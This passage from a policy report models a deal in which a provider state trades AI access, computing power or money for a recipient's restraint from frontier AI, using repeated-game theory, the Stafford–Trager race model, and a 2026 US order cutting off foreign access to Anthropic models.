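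A provider would face the same difficulty. If the conditions above hold and the recipient understands them, every alarm is false, so the provider has to suspend benefits to a state it has good reason to think innocent. But if the provider ignores alarms for this reason, the recipient can safely break out. With a false alarm every 20 years of operation on average and an 11-year suspension after each one, the deal would be in force only about 65 percent of the time. A recipient's parliament seems very unlikely to accept that. Further inspections after an alarm could help by letting the provider clear an innocent recipient before suspending any benefits.

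The provider also has to decide how much evidence justifies a suspension. In a survey quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce writes that punishing more often but less severely generally loses efficiency, because a wider trigger distinguishes good behaviour from bad less accurately. Suppose the provider in the example acts only on strong evidence, which lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6 and ε from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. It then needs a 15-year suspension instead of an 11-year one, but the deal is worth 97 instead of 76. Longer suspensions on strong evidence are therefore better in this example, even though the provider misses more breakouts.

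Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, show that in some of the best symmetric equilibria of Green and Porter's model, firms produce only two quantities, and two sets of prices determine which one they produce next. A provider with a similar rule would not need a long schedule of partial penalties.

Penance can also replace suspension when alarms may be false. At q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, five years of unpaid restraint deter as well as 11 years of suspension, if inspectors can verify the restraint. The deal is worth about 75 to the recipient, almost the same as before, and the provider keeps the restraint it wants. The recipient would still gain by accepting the penance after a false alarm, but its government would have to explain to voters why the country was accepting a penalty for a violation it had not committed.

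### When both sides would rather start again

Even after a real breakout, the provider may not want to carry out the punishment for its full length. While the benefits are suspended, the provider loses the recipient's restraint and the recipient loses the benefits, so both would be better off resuming the deal at once. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out their agreeing to abandon the punishment, because it considers only deviations by one party at a time.

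The threat is weaker if the recipient expects the benefits to resume early. Suppose the provider announces a permanent withdrawal, but the recipient thinks there is some chance each year that the benefits will be restored. At δ = 0.9, the threat no longer deters breakout once that chance exceeds about 14 percent. A six-year suspension is much easier to undermine. If the recipient sees even a 7 percent chance that the provider will relent after the first year, its expected loss falls below 40 and it breaks out. A provider that doubts its own resolve should therefore announce a longer suspension than the formula requires.

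Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, propose a stricter test for threats when the players can talk to each other. They call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the players can never both gain by switching from the part of the plan they have reached to another part of the same plan. A grim trigger fails this test in the AI bargain because both sides would gain by returning to the deal after a breakout.

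Suspending benefits for any length of time fails for the same reason, but penance, in which the recipient keeps forgoing frontier AI without receiving benefits, does not. The recipient would like to resume the normal deal early, but the provider has no reason to agree, because getting restraint without providing benefits is its best outcome.

Farrell and Maskin's general condition requires, for each player, a pair of actions that punishes that player while leaving the other at least as well off as under the deal. The punished player's best reply must also give it less than the deal does. The penance satisfies both parts. The provider prefers restraint without having to provide benefits, and the recipient's best alternative to the penance is to develop AI without benefits, which gives it 0 instead of the deal's 10.

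The same condition has to hold when the provider cheats. As punishment, the provider would have to supply benefits for a while as the recipient developed frontier AI. This creates the right incentives in theory, but no provider that feared frontier AI would agree to help build it.

van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, disproved Farrell's initial conjecture that renegotiation would rule out cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma altogether. If the players are patient enough, strategies in which the punishing player always profits from the punishment can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. A review of the published version, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), calls Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof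 Equilibrium*, accept the correction and add that cooperation requires no more patience than it does when renegotiation is impossible.

Renegotiation does limit cooperation in other games. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that compete on price, an arrangement that maximises their joint profit survives only if each firm gets at least almost a third of it. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in the proof of the general condition by making the requirements slightly stricter.

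The penance works only if the provider is better off while it withholds benefits. A government that gives away money saves by stopping, but one whose companies earn revenue from the recipient loses that revenue. If this loss exceeds the savings, both sides will again prefer to restart early.

Distrust may also make an early restart less likely. *Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that a player who has cheated will struggle to convince others that it won't cheat again. In some games this allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach does, because players cannot so easily talk their way out of a punishment. A provider that has just discovered a secret data centre would probably not believe a promise to behave better, which makes its threat to keep withholding benefits more credible. Economists have not settled on a single way to model renegotiation, which *Explicit Renegotiation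 in Repeated Games* describes as a longstanding challenge.

### Which violations to forgive

Temporary withdrawal suits an unlicensed training run that inspectors can stop before it produces a useful model. The recipient can delete the unfinished model and move the chips to a monitored site, so it keeps little advantage when the deal resumes. The gain from the violation is probably smaller too. If it is 10 instead of 40, either a two-year suspension or one year of penance is enough to deter the violation at δ = 0.9. False alarms are also more likely with this kind of violation, because a permitted run can look much like a forbidden one. Permanent withdrawal would therefore end many useful deals for a small increase in deterrence.

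A recipient that has finished a frontier system goes on using it during the suspension, so if the system brings in 4 a year, the recipient loses 6 instead of 10 in each suspended year. The suspension then has to last 13 years if the recipient gives up the system when the benefits return, and 18 years if it keeps the system. If the system brings in 8 a year, even permanent withdrawal is not enough, as shown in the previous section.

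The provider also can't be sure that the recipient has given anything up. A trained model is a set of files, and a government that deletes one copy in front of inspectors may have another elsewhere. If the benefits resumed, the provider might be rewarding restraint that no longer existed. The provider therefore has less to gain from reviving the deal after the recipient has finished a system than after a training run was stopped partway, which makes the threat of permanent withdrawal more credible. But the provider might still want to offer benefits in exchange for not building the next, more capable system, and a recipient that expected such an offer would be less deterred from building the first.

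Suspending benefits for two years if a state stops a forbidden run, and withdrawing them permanently if it finishes, would also give a state caught midway a reason to stop. If every forbidden run led to permanent withdrawal, that state would have no benefits left to protect and might as well finish. At δ = 0.9, benefits that resume after two years have a present value of 81, so the recipient stops unless finishing the system is worth more to it than that.

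## Which deals can last, and whether the provider keeps paying

The provider can cheat too, by accepting a year of restraint and then failing to deliver the benefits. A deal therefore lasts only if the provider also does better by keeping its promise.

### The provider's condition

Let s be the value to the provider, per period, of the recipient's restraint, and let k be what the benefits cost the provider per period. Set the provider's payoff without a deal to zero. If both sides keep the deal forever, the provider gets s − k in every period. If it withholds the benefits while the recipient is still holding back, it gets the full s in that period and zero afterwards, because the recipient then develops AI as it likes. The provider keeps paying when

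(s − k) / (1 − δ) ≥ s, or δs ≥ k.

If the provider stops paying, it saves k every year starting now but loses s every year starting next year. Because the loss starts a year later than the saving, s has to be somewhat larger than k for the provider to keep paying.

With money, the provider gives up what the recipient gets, so k = B. At δ = 0.9, the smallest benefit that keeps the recipient in the deal is 10.44, so s must be at least 10.44/0.9, or 11.6. If the provider gives up only a quarter of what the benefit is worth to the recipient, an s of 2.9 is enough.

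| δ of both sides | Smallest sufficient B | Smallest s if the benefit is money | Smallest s if it costs a quarter of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23.14 | 33.06 | 8.27 |
| 0.8 | 16.00 | 20.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 10.44 | 11.60 | 2.90 |
| 0.95 | 8.11 | 8.53 | 2.13 |
| 0.99 | 6.40 | 6.47 | 1.62 |

In this table, impatience on either side makes the deal harder to sustain, because an impatient recipient needs a larger benefit and an impatient provider puts less weight on the restraint it gets in return.

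If the provider pays in money, restraint must always be worth more to the provider than the recipient gives up by holding back, which is 6 in the example. Restraint can be worth less than that if the benefit is worth much more to the recipient than the provider gives up to supply it. At δ = 0.9, a deal can last even if restraint is worth only 3 to the provider, because the provider gives up 2.6 to supply a benefit worth 10.44 to the recipient. But two such states could probably trade without any promise about AI. The no-deal payoff would then have to include the gains from that trade, leaving less of B to reward restraint.

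The condition also assumes that the recipient can restart its AI programme within a year. If it needs longer, the provider enjoys free restraint in the meantime. Let m be the number of years of restraint the provider still gets after it stops paying, including the current one. The condition becomes

δ^m × s ≥ k.

For a money benefit of 10.44 at δ = 0.9, s must be at least 17.7 if m is 5 and 29.9 if m is 10. A recipient that closes its laboratories and lets its engineers emigrate therefore gives the provider a reason to stop paying. The recipient would be safer keeping some ability to build frontier AI, even though this worries the provider.

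### How wide the range of deals is

The recipient's condition sets a lower limit on B, and the provider's sets an upper limit. Suppose restraint is worth 20 a year to the provider and the benefit is money. At δ = 0.9, the recipient needs at least 10.44, and the provider will pay at most 0.9 × 20, or 18. With a grim trigger on both sides, every benefit from 10.44 to 18 can be part of an equilibrium.

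Together the two sides gain 14 a year, the 20 that restraint is worth to the provider minus the 6 that the recipient gives up. At the lower end of the range, the recipient gets 4.44 of this and the provider 9.56. At the upper end, the recipient gets 12 and the provider 2. An even split would need a B of 13, which is inside the range, but neither condition favours it.

Sometimes an even split is impossible. If restraint is worth only 12 to the provider, the joint gain is 6 a year and an even split would need a B of 9, at which the recipient would break out. A deal can last only if B is between 10.44 and 10.8, which gives the recipient at least 74 percent of the joint gain. The recipient gets this much because it has the opportunity to cheat, so the provider would improve its own terms by making breakout less rewarding.

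### The folk theorems

The range is a simple case of the folk theorem, a general result so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. The theorem has several versions, which all use three definitions.

A player's *average payoff* is the discounted sum of its payoffs multiplied by 1 − δ. A steady payoff of 10 per period therefore has an average of 10 at any δ.

A set of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if it is a weighted average of the one-period game's outcomes. With s = 20 and a money benefit of 16, the four outcomes, with the recipient's payoff first, are (10, 4), (−6, 20), (50, −16) and (0, 0). If the recipient always complies and the provider pays in three years out of four, the weights are roughly three-quarters on the first outcome and one-quarter on the second, which gives (6, 8).

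Payoffs are *individually rational* if each player gets more than its minimax value, the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the basic game both values are 0, because the recipient can always develop AI on its own and the provider can always stop paying.

The two best-known versions are these:

- Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, starts from a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. Take any feasible payoffs that give every player more than that equilibrium does. There is then some level of δ below 1 above which a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields exactly those average payoffs.
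- Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove the same for any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax value. This holds for all games with two players. With three or more, the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs must also have as many dimensions as there are players.

Friedman's strategies use a grim trigger that returns the players to the one-period equilibrium. He considered only Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

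Their own proof for two players uses a temporary punishment. After a violation, each player holds the other to its minimax value for a fixed number of periods, and then they return to the deal. If either departs from the punishment, it restarts. Earlier proofs, which assumed no discounting, relied on the threat of ever longer punishments to make players carry out a punishment. That threat can fail when players discount, because the distant years of a long punishment count for little.

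In the basic bargain, both versions cover the same deals because the one-period equilibrium already holds both sides to zero. The versions differ when the provider profits from the benefit. If the benefit is chips that the provider sells at a profit of 3 a year, the provider would rather keep selling even after a breakout, so in the one-period equilibrium the recipient breaks out and the sales continue. The recipient gets 50 from this equilibrium and only 10 from the deal, so Friedman's theorem does not show that the deal can last.

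A temporary embargo can still work. Suppose a breakout triggers six years without sales, and any sale during that time restarts the six years. Six years is enough to deter the recipient at δ = 0.9, as in the previous section. While the deal is in force, the provider gains 23 a year, 20 from the recipient's restraint and 3 in profit. If it sells in the first year of the embargo, it gains 3 but loses about 12 in present value because the deal returns a year later, so it keeps the embargo. But like other suspensions, the embargo fails Farrell and Maskin's test for renegotiation.

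The second version also covers deals that leave the recipient worse off than if the provider had never approached it. Suppose the provider can impose sanctions that leave the recipient with −5 a year at best, which makes −5 the recipient's minimax value. If both sides are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the recipient forgoes frontier AI for a benefit of 2 and ends up with −4 a year.

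The extra requirement for larger groups matters because punishing one player may also hurt the punishers, who then need a reward. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Any two can hold the third to zero, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, because rewarding the two punishers would also reward the player they are punishing. A coalition of providers with identical interests would have the same problem disciplining a member, but the interests of real states usually differ enough to avoid it.

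### What the theorems do not predict

A folk theorem shows that a deal can last if the players are patient enough, but not whether they are. For example, the theorem covers a deal with a benefit of 10, because both sides get more than zero. But the recipient keeps that deal only if its δ is at least 0.909, so at 0.9 it breaks out.

The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. With s = 20, k = 16 and enough patience, one equilibrium lets the recipient break out every tenth year while the provider goes on paying. The recipient averages about 14 and the provider about 2, so both prefer this arrangement to no deal, and the threat of ending it can sustain it.

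Doubts about the other side's motives further widen the range of deals that can last. When both sides know which year is a deal's last, each normally expects the other to cheat in that year, which removes the reason to comply the year before, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this need not happen in a long game if each player has a small chance of being a type that keeps the deal until someone breaks it, even against its own interest. An ordinary player then has a reason to comply early on, in case the other player is that type.

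Their proof gives a cautious estimate of how much time this takes. Suppose each side thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is stubborn, and neither discounts the future. With s = 20 and a money benefit of 16, the proof guarantees that the recipient complies as long as at least 56 years remain, and that the provider pays as long as at least 87 remain. Cooperation might survive much closer to the end, but the proof does not ensure it. Fudenberg and Maskin can also support every other outcome that the folk theorem allows by assuming other, equally unlikely kinds of stubbornness. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing what kind of irrationality each government suspects in the other.

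### Choosing one deal

The states therefore have to settle on one deal among many. Fearon describes a bargaining problem as one in which all parties prefer any of several self-enforcing agreements to no agreement, but rank those agreements differently. He notes that the folk theorems imply that practically every infinitely repeated game with mixed motives is a bargaining problem.

Fearon argues that in nearly all attempts at cooperation, states must first agree on terms and then prevent cheating. Earlier scholars had often assigned these problems to different issues, treating cheating as the difficulty in arms control, for example, and choosing a common rule as the difficulty in technical standards. In an AI deal, the states would bargain over the size of B, which training runs count as a breakout, and what access inspectors get.

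The second section described how patience encourages each side to hold out for better terms. The range of possible deals shows how much they are bargaining over. At δ = 0.9, the difference between the best and worst deal for the recipient is 7.56 a year, worth 76 today. At δ = 0.99, the range widens to between 6.40 and 19.80 a year, a difference worth about 1,340 today.

A patient state also loses less by waiting. Suppose a recipient can accept a benefit of 12 now, for a net benefit of 6, or hold out for 16, for a net benefit of 10. The better terms are worth waiting up to four years for at δ = 0.9, and up to 50 years at δ = 0.99. The provider can reason in the same way about holding out for a lower price.

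Uncertainty makes the delay worse because each side can bluff about the least it would accept. A recipient has reason to exaggerate what it loses through restraint, and a provider to play down what that restraint is worth to it. Institutions can also add to the delay. Many scholars had argued that lasting international bodies help cooperation because states expect to keep dealing with each other. Fearon replies that the same expectation makes winning good terms at the start more valuable. He suggests that the early Cold War arms competition fits his account better than the older one.

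In most treaty negotiations, delay postpones the gains from cooperation. It could also change what the parties are bargaining about when the treaty covers AI, because the recipient can keep developing the technology while it negotiates.

### When one move changes the game for good

The folk theorems assume that the players face the same one-period game every time. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extends the result to games whose payoffs depend on a changing situation, such as the amount of technology each side has, which the players' own choices can alter. According to Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, his theorem requires three things:

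1. The payoffs that are feasible in the long run do not depend on the situation in which the game starts.
2. The set of those payoffs has full dimension, as in the theorem for three or more players.
3. The players' long-run minimax values do not depend on the starting situation either.

A breakout with lasting gains violates the third condition. Before the breakout, the provider can hold the recipient to 0. Afterwards, the recipient has its own system, which yields an advantage of f in every period, so the provider can't hold the recipient below f. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a patient recipient will comply. In the earlier example, no level of patience was enough when f was 10.

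Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, prove a folk theorem for games in which no single player can prevent the game from returning to any situation. This rules out games where one player can make a permanent change, as a recipient could if it were able to hide a copy of a finished model. As an extreme case, they note that any one-period game can be the first round of an endless game that then stays in one situation permanently. Later rounds cannot deter cheating if the first round decides everything.

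Greater patience can even undo an agreement when moves are irreversible. In an example by Renault and Ziliotto, two players could share a prize by giving all of it to the first for N periods and then to the second permanently. Each can block the arrangement at the start and secure half the prize's value, so each must expect exactly half from sharing. This works only if the discount factor δ satisfies δ^N = 1/2 for some whole number N. The players can share when δ is about 0.891 (N = 6) or 0.906 (N = 7), but not when it is 0.9. As δ approaches 1, the agreement keeps switching between possible and impossible. A more elaborate example behaves similarly even after small changes to the payoffs.

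Faster monitoring raises δ in an ordinary repeated game, but it helps less when the game changes over time. In *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games with Infrequent State Changes*, Peski and Wiseman study games in which the periods get shorter while the situation keeps changing at the same rate in calendar time. They find that some payoffs may be unattainable even though they come from strategies that never leave a player with less than its minimax value. A provider that inspects weekly instead of yearly can react sooner, but AI still advances just as much in a year.

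### A race in which the leader shares technology

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse an AI deal in a game that changes over time. They take the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not build weapons. Their draft is labelled "preliminary", and the Centre for the Governance of AI's page for it listed no later version in December 2025.

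The players are a leader and a laggard, which correspond to the provider and the recipient. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, and the leader's is larger. In every period the game goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research produces a discovery with a fixed probability. Separately, it may cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
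3. A discovery that goes beyond everything known so far may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries this will take.
4. The state that is ahead can give the other some or all of the knowledge the other lacks. Shared knowledge carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

Each piece of knowledge yields a fixed benefit in every period. A state keeps the whole benefit if only it has the knowledge, and the two states split the benefit evenly if both have it. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it receives a further benefit in every later period, and the other state suffers a loss.

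If neither state responds to what the other has done, the outcome depends on how useful basic advances are. When they are very useful, both states do research until one of them wins. When they are less useful, a state gives up once it falls too far behind. If research is unrewarding enough, neither state does any.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. The deal is enforced by a grim trigger: if the leader fails to share after a discovery, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and both go back to what they would have done without it, which is usually to race.

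The leader becomes certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. But the laggard makes a large concession by accepting that it will lose. If China would refuse any deal that kept it permanently in second place, as Salib and Goldstein claim, it would not agree to be the laggard here.

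### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Stafford and Trager find that a deal is easiest when the laggard is far behind only if the benefit from each basic advance is below a certain level. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. When it holds, a distant laggard stays out of the race for one of two reasons. Research may not be worthwhile for a state with so little chance of winning, so the leader need not share anything. Or the laggard would still do research, so the leader shares to avoid the failures it would cause.

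When basic advances are more valuable, a distant laggard does research regardless of its chance of winning. The leader has little fear of being overtaken, so it would rather keep its discoveries than share them to stop the laggard's research. A deal is then possible only if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader but too far behind to prefer a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

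In one of their examples δ is 0.95. Research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. Each piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, and the expected harm from failures is 0.25 for each period of research by either state. The winner gets 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The result depends on how many discoveries the leader is ahead:

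| Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prefers to race | would share | race |
| 2 | accepts the deal | would share | deal |
| 3 or more | accepts the deal | prefers not to share | race |

Giving away one older discovery lowers the leader's payoff by half of 0.9 in every later period, a loss of about 8.6 in present value. Losing the race instead of winning it would lower the payoff by 5 in every later period, a loss of 95 valued at the time of the breakthrough. When the laggard is close, the leader gives up little by sharing compared with the loss it protects against. As the gap grows, losing the race becomes less likely, but the leader still gives up the same amount with each shared discovery.

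This also explains why higher stakes can make a deal possible. If the loser loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal whatever the gap, because losing no longer hurts it much. But the leader also has less to fear from a race, so it prefers not to share, whatever the gap. A deal requires stakes high enough that the leader prefers sharing to racing, and a laggard far enough behind to accept.

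The Goldilocks result comes partly from numerical calculations. Stafford and Trager list four conditions that are together sufficient for it: discoveries are frequent, basic advances have a middling value, each discovery is unlikely to end the race, and the stakes are high. If basic advances are too valuable, a race occurs at any gap. The figure of 2 has no meaning outside the example, because nobody can count real AI discoveries in equal units.

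### When neither side can see what the other is doing

In the basic version of the model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider a version in which the laggard can do research in secret. Using its discoveries openly would reveal the research, so the laggard earns nothing extra from them until it ends the deal. A failure during testing would also expose it. But if the secret research goes badly, the laggard still receives the leader's technology and falls no further behind.

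In some cases secret research is so tempting that the leader expects the laggard to cheat and refuses to share from the start. In others the laggard keeps its promise even though the leader cannot check. This happens when transformative AI is probably many periods away, or when failures are likely or damaging, so that a small chance of winning does not justify the expense and the risk. For some parameter values the laggard would hold back even if secret research could never cause a failure, because it gets the leader's basic discoveries either way and would rather not pay for its own.

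These results are more hopeful than the earlier conditions on detection, but they depend on research being expensive compared with the chance of winning. A provider could rely on them less if the recipient believed transformative AI was close. Stafford and Trager add that a large secret programme would require hiring and purchases that other states would probably notice. They also suggest that some room for small-scale cheating could help by drawing in laggards that would otherwise refuse to join.

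In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so it can't tell whether the leader owes it anything. The two sides instead agree that the leader will share one discovery at fixed intervals. If the leader makes a discovery in a fifth of all periods and shares one every five periods, the gap stays constant on average. But about a third of all five-period stretches will contain no discovery, and after enough bad luck the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the deal ends even though neither side cheated, much as false alarms can end a deal under a grim trigger. Stafford and Trager find that such an agreement can still be an equilibrium when discoveries have a moderate probability and value and each is unlikely to be the final one.

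### Why payments can unravel

Stafford and Trager then consider deals in which the leader pays the laggard not to do research, instead of sharing technology with it. These deals sometimes work, including in some cases where sharing technology does not. But because the leader keeps its discoveries to itself, each one widens the gap, so the laggard becomes less of a threat and the leader is willing to pay less.

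If the laggard would give up the race once it was far enough behind, the leader can eventually stop paying without consequences. A laggard that expects this is better off restarting its research while it still has a chance. The leader, expecting that, stops paying even earlier. As with a known last payment, this backward reasoning may keep the deal from ever starting. A single large payment at the start also fails, for the reason given in the second section.

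Whether the payments unravel depends on how quickly the leader advances. Suppose that in the running example, with b = 10, G = 40 and δ = 0.9, one more discovery would put the provider out of reach and end the payments. If a discovery comes with probability ν each year, the recipient weights next year's payment by 0.9 × (1 − ν). It complies only if that weight is at least 0.8, so ν can be at most about 11 percent. If discoveries come faster, the recipient breaks out at this stage. Both sides can foresee this, so the stage before it becomes the last one in which payments are possible. The same calculation then applies to that stage and, in turn, to every earlier one.

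Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the gap constant. The laggard could rejoin the race in year ten with as good a chance as in year one, so the leader has the same reason to keep sharing. In Spaniel's model of nuclear bargaining, the rising state can still threaten to build while it accepts ordinary concessions. The choice between money and technology therefore depends on whether a state that stops work on frontier AI loses its ability to start again. If it does, a recipient that accepts only money needs another way to preserve that ability, such as a permitted research programme.

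Stafford and Trager acknowledge that money has an advantage if something unforeseen tempts the recipient to break out, because the growing gap makes a race less likely to succeed. They also mention that the leader could let the laggard use its technology without learning how it works. The gap would then probably keep growing, much as it does when the leader pays money.

Technology sharing suits a provider whose main concern is to stay ahead. Using a separate model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A constant gap would help to prevent that. But each transfer adds to what the recipient knows, and some of that knowledge could help it build dangerous systems of its own, however far ahead the provider has moved. A provider that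 fears misuse or loss of control in the recipient's hands would have to share technology that keeps the recipient's threat to rejoin the race credible without bringing it closer to building such systems.

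## Model access, computing power and money as the benefit

So far this report has treated the benefit as a number, usually 16 a year. The form of the benefit also matters, because a provider can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't take back money it has already paid.

### Access to models

A recipient with access to a model sends requests over the internet to computers that the provider controls, and never holds the model. The provider pays mainly for the computing power that answers the requests, and Dennis and colleagues noted in early 2025 that its price was falling rapidly. If the recipient pays for access, the provider may make a profit.

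Retail price is a poor measure of what access is worth to the recipient. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. Free subscriptions would reach people who could not afford them, but many of those people would rather have the money.

The value of access also depends on what the recipient could use instead. Suppose the provider offers its current best model, worth 16 a year more than the best alternative, and never updates it. If that advantage halves every year because free models and rival suppliers catch up, all future access is worth only about 13 today at δ = 0.9. The recipient gives up 54 by holding back over the same years, so it would break out even if doing so brought no immediate gain.

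The provider therefore has to promise access to each new model as it appears, or to one that trails the best by a fixed time. Foreign users can't count on getting new models on release. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that in June 2026 OpenAI agreed to a US government request to offer GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the administration had approved.

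A provider could instead hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that the recipient could run the model on its own computers. The provider could not take the weights back after a breakout, so the recipient would lose only future updates.

### How quickly access can stop

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). TimesLIVE's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business said late that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

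The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. TechnoMag's *US Government Orders Anthropic to Cut Off Top AI Models* reports that businesses and researchers in Zimbabwe lost the new models without notice but could still use the older Opus 4.8.

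Two weeks later, the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list also covered their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had promised to address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

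This dispute was between a government and a company and involved no broken promise by a foreign state, but it shows that a provider can stop access within hours. The order came only three days after the models' release, and in that time the government learned of the problem and decided what to do. A hidden training programme would take much longer to find. But if the provider has nine months to respond, as in one of the earlier examples, and stopping access takes a day, it can spend almost all of that time finding and confirming the breakout.

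The government may have decided too quickly. It acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the case was close to a false alarm. A provider that can act within hours has less time to catch such mistakes.

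A recipient might also conclude that it could lose access however well it behaves. Suppose its r + h is 0.105, which corresponds to a δ of 0.9 when the provider takes a year to respond. If it then expects a 5 percent chance each year of losing access permanently for reasons unrelated to its conduct, the longest response time at which it still complies falls from 25 months to 17.

### What a cut-off leaves behind

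The June order applied only to the newest models, so users lost only the advantage those models had over the next best. With B = 16 and δ = 0.9, a recipient facing complete and permanent withdrawal loses 144 in future benefits but gains 54 by no longer holding back, for a net loss of 90. If it could keep more than about 35 percent of the benefit by using older models or getting around the ban, the net loss would fall below the breakout gain of 40.

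A ban that applies only to users in one country can be easy to get around. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half owned by organisations in China and other countries it considered adversarial, wherever the companies operated. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that Anthropic wanted to close a loophole that let foreign parent companies or their subsidiaries reach its technology. A provider cutting off a recipient state would face the same problem with that state's companies abroad.

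An executive told the *Financial Times* that the same change could reduce Anthropic's revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", a rare figure for what withdrawal costs a provider, and that rivals might win the business. Profit would fall by less, since serving those customers also costs money. Anthropic accepted the loss, but a government might meet more resistance if it had to impose one on several competing companies.

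Access can also raise the breakout gain. One of Anthropic's stated concerns was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. A recipient could collect these outputs for months while appearing to comply, and would still have them after the provider ended its access.

### Computing power as a service

A provider can supply computing power by giving the recipient remote access to chips in its data centres. Dennis and colleagues point out that the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw this access as needed, and that the recipient avoids a large investment in hardware that would be hard to resell. In the compliance condition, remote access to chips works much like access to a model.

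Computing power is expensive to supply because chips are scarce, and the provider gives up whatever else it could have done with them. Its value to the recipient depends on the recipient's other resources. A country without enough engineers may be unable to make much use of a large cluster, and the same shortage would limit what it could gain from a breakout.

The form of access affects the breakout gain. Infrastructure as a service lets customers control rented hardware almost directly, while platform as a service lets them build applications with tools the provider has set up. Dennis and colleagues recommend direct control for advanced users who want to develop new kinds of AI systems, but those users are also the most able to train a forbidden model. A provider worried about breakout would therefore prefer to offer the platform, even if the recipient valued it less.

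With remote access, the provider can at least see how many of its chips the recipient is using and for how long. That should help it notice a large training run on its machines. But if the recipient finishes the run and copies the model elsewhere, ending its access to the chips does not take the model away. The recipient then loses less, because it keeps the lasting advantage f from the earlier section.

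### Chips that stay with the recipient

If the provider delivers chips instead, it can stop only future deliveries. Suppose the chips in the recipient's data centres are worth 10 a year to it and lose 25 percent of their value annually, and the provider delivers enough new ones each year to keep the total at 10. If deliveries stop, the remaining chips are worth 7.5 next year, about 5.6 the year after, and so on. At δ = 0.9, the use of those chips from next year on is worth 20.8 today.

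The recipient would lose 90 if a service worth 10 a year ended, but only about 69 if chip deliveries stopped, because the chips it already has would still provide 20.8 of that value. Valuing the missing shipments directly gives the same result. Each shipment adds 2.5 to the yearly value of the stock and is worth 7.7 over the life of its chips, so losing one every year from next year on is a loss of 9 × 7.7, or about 69.

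If d is the share of their value that the chips lose each year, the general formula for the lost benefit is

δdB / [(1 − δ)(1 − δ(1 − d))].

A recipient that breaks out also no longer bears the burden of restraint, so the compliance condition compares G with this loss minus δF/(1 − δ). The table applies this to the running example, with F = 6, G = 40 and δ = 0.9.

| Value lost each year | Loss when deliveries stop, per benefit of 10 | Smallest sufficient B |
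|---|---|---|
| 100% (same as a service) | 90.0 | 10.44 |
| 50% | 81.8 | 11.49 |
| 25% | 69.2 | 13.58 |
| 15% | 57.4 | 16.36 |
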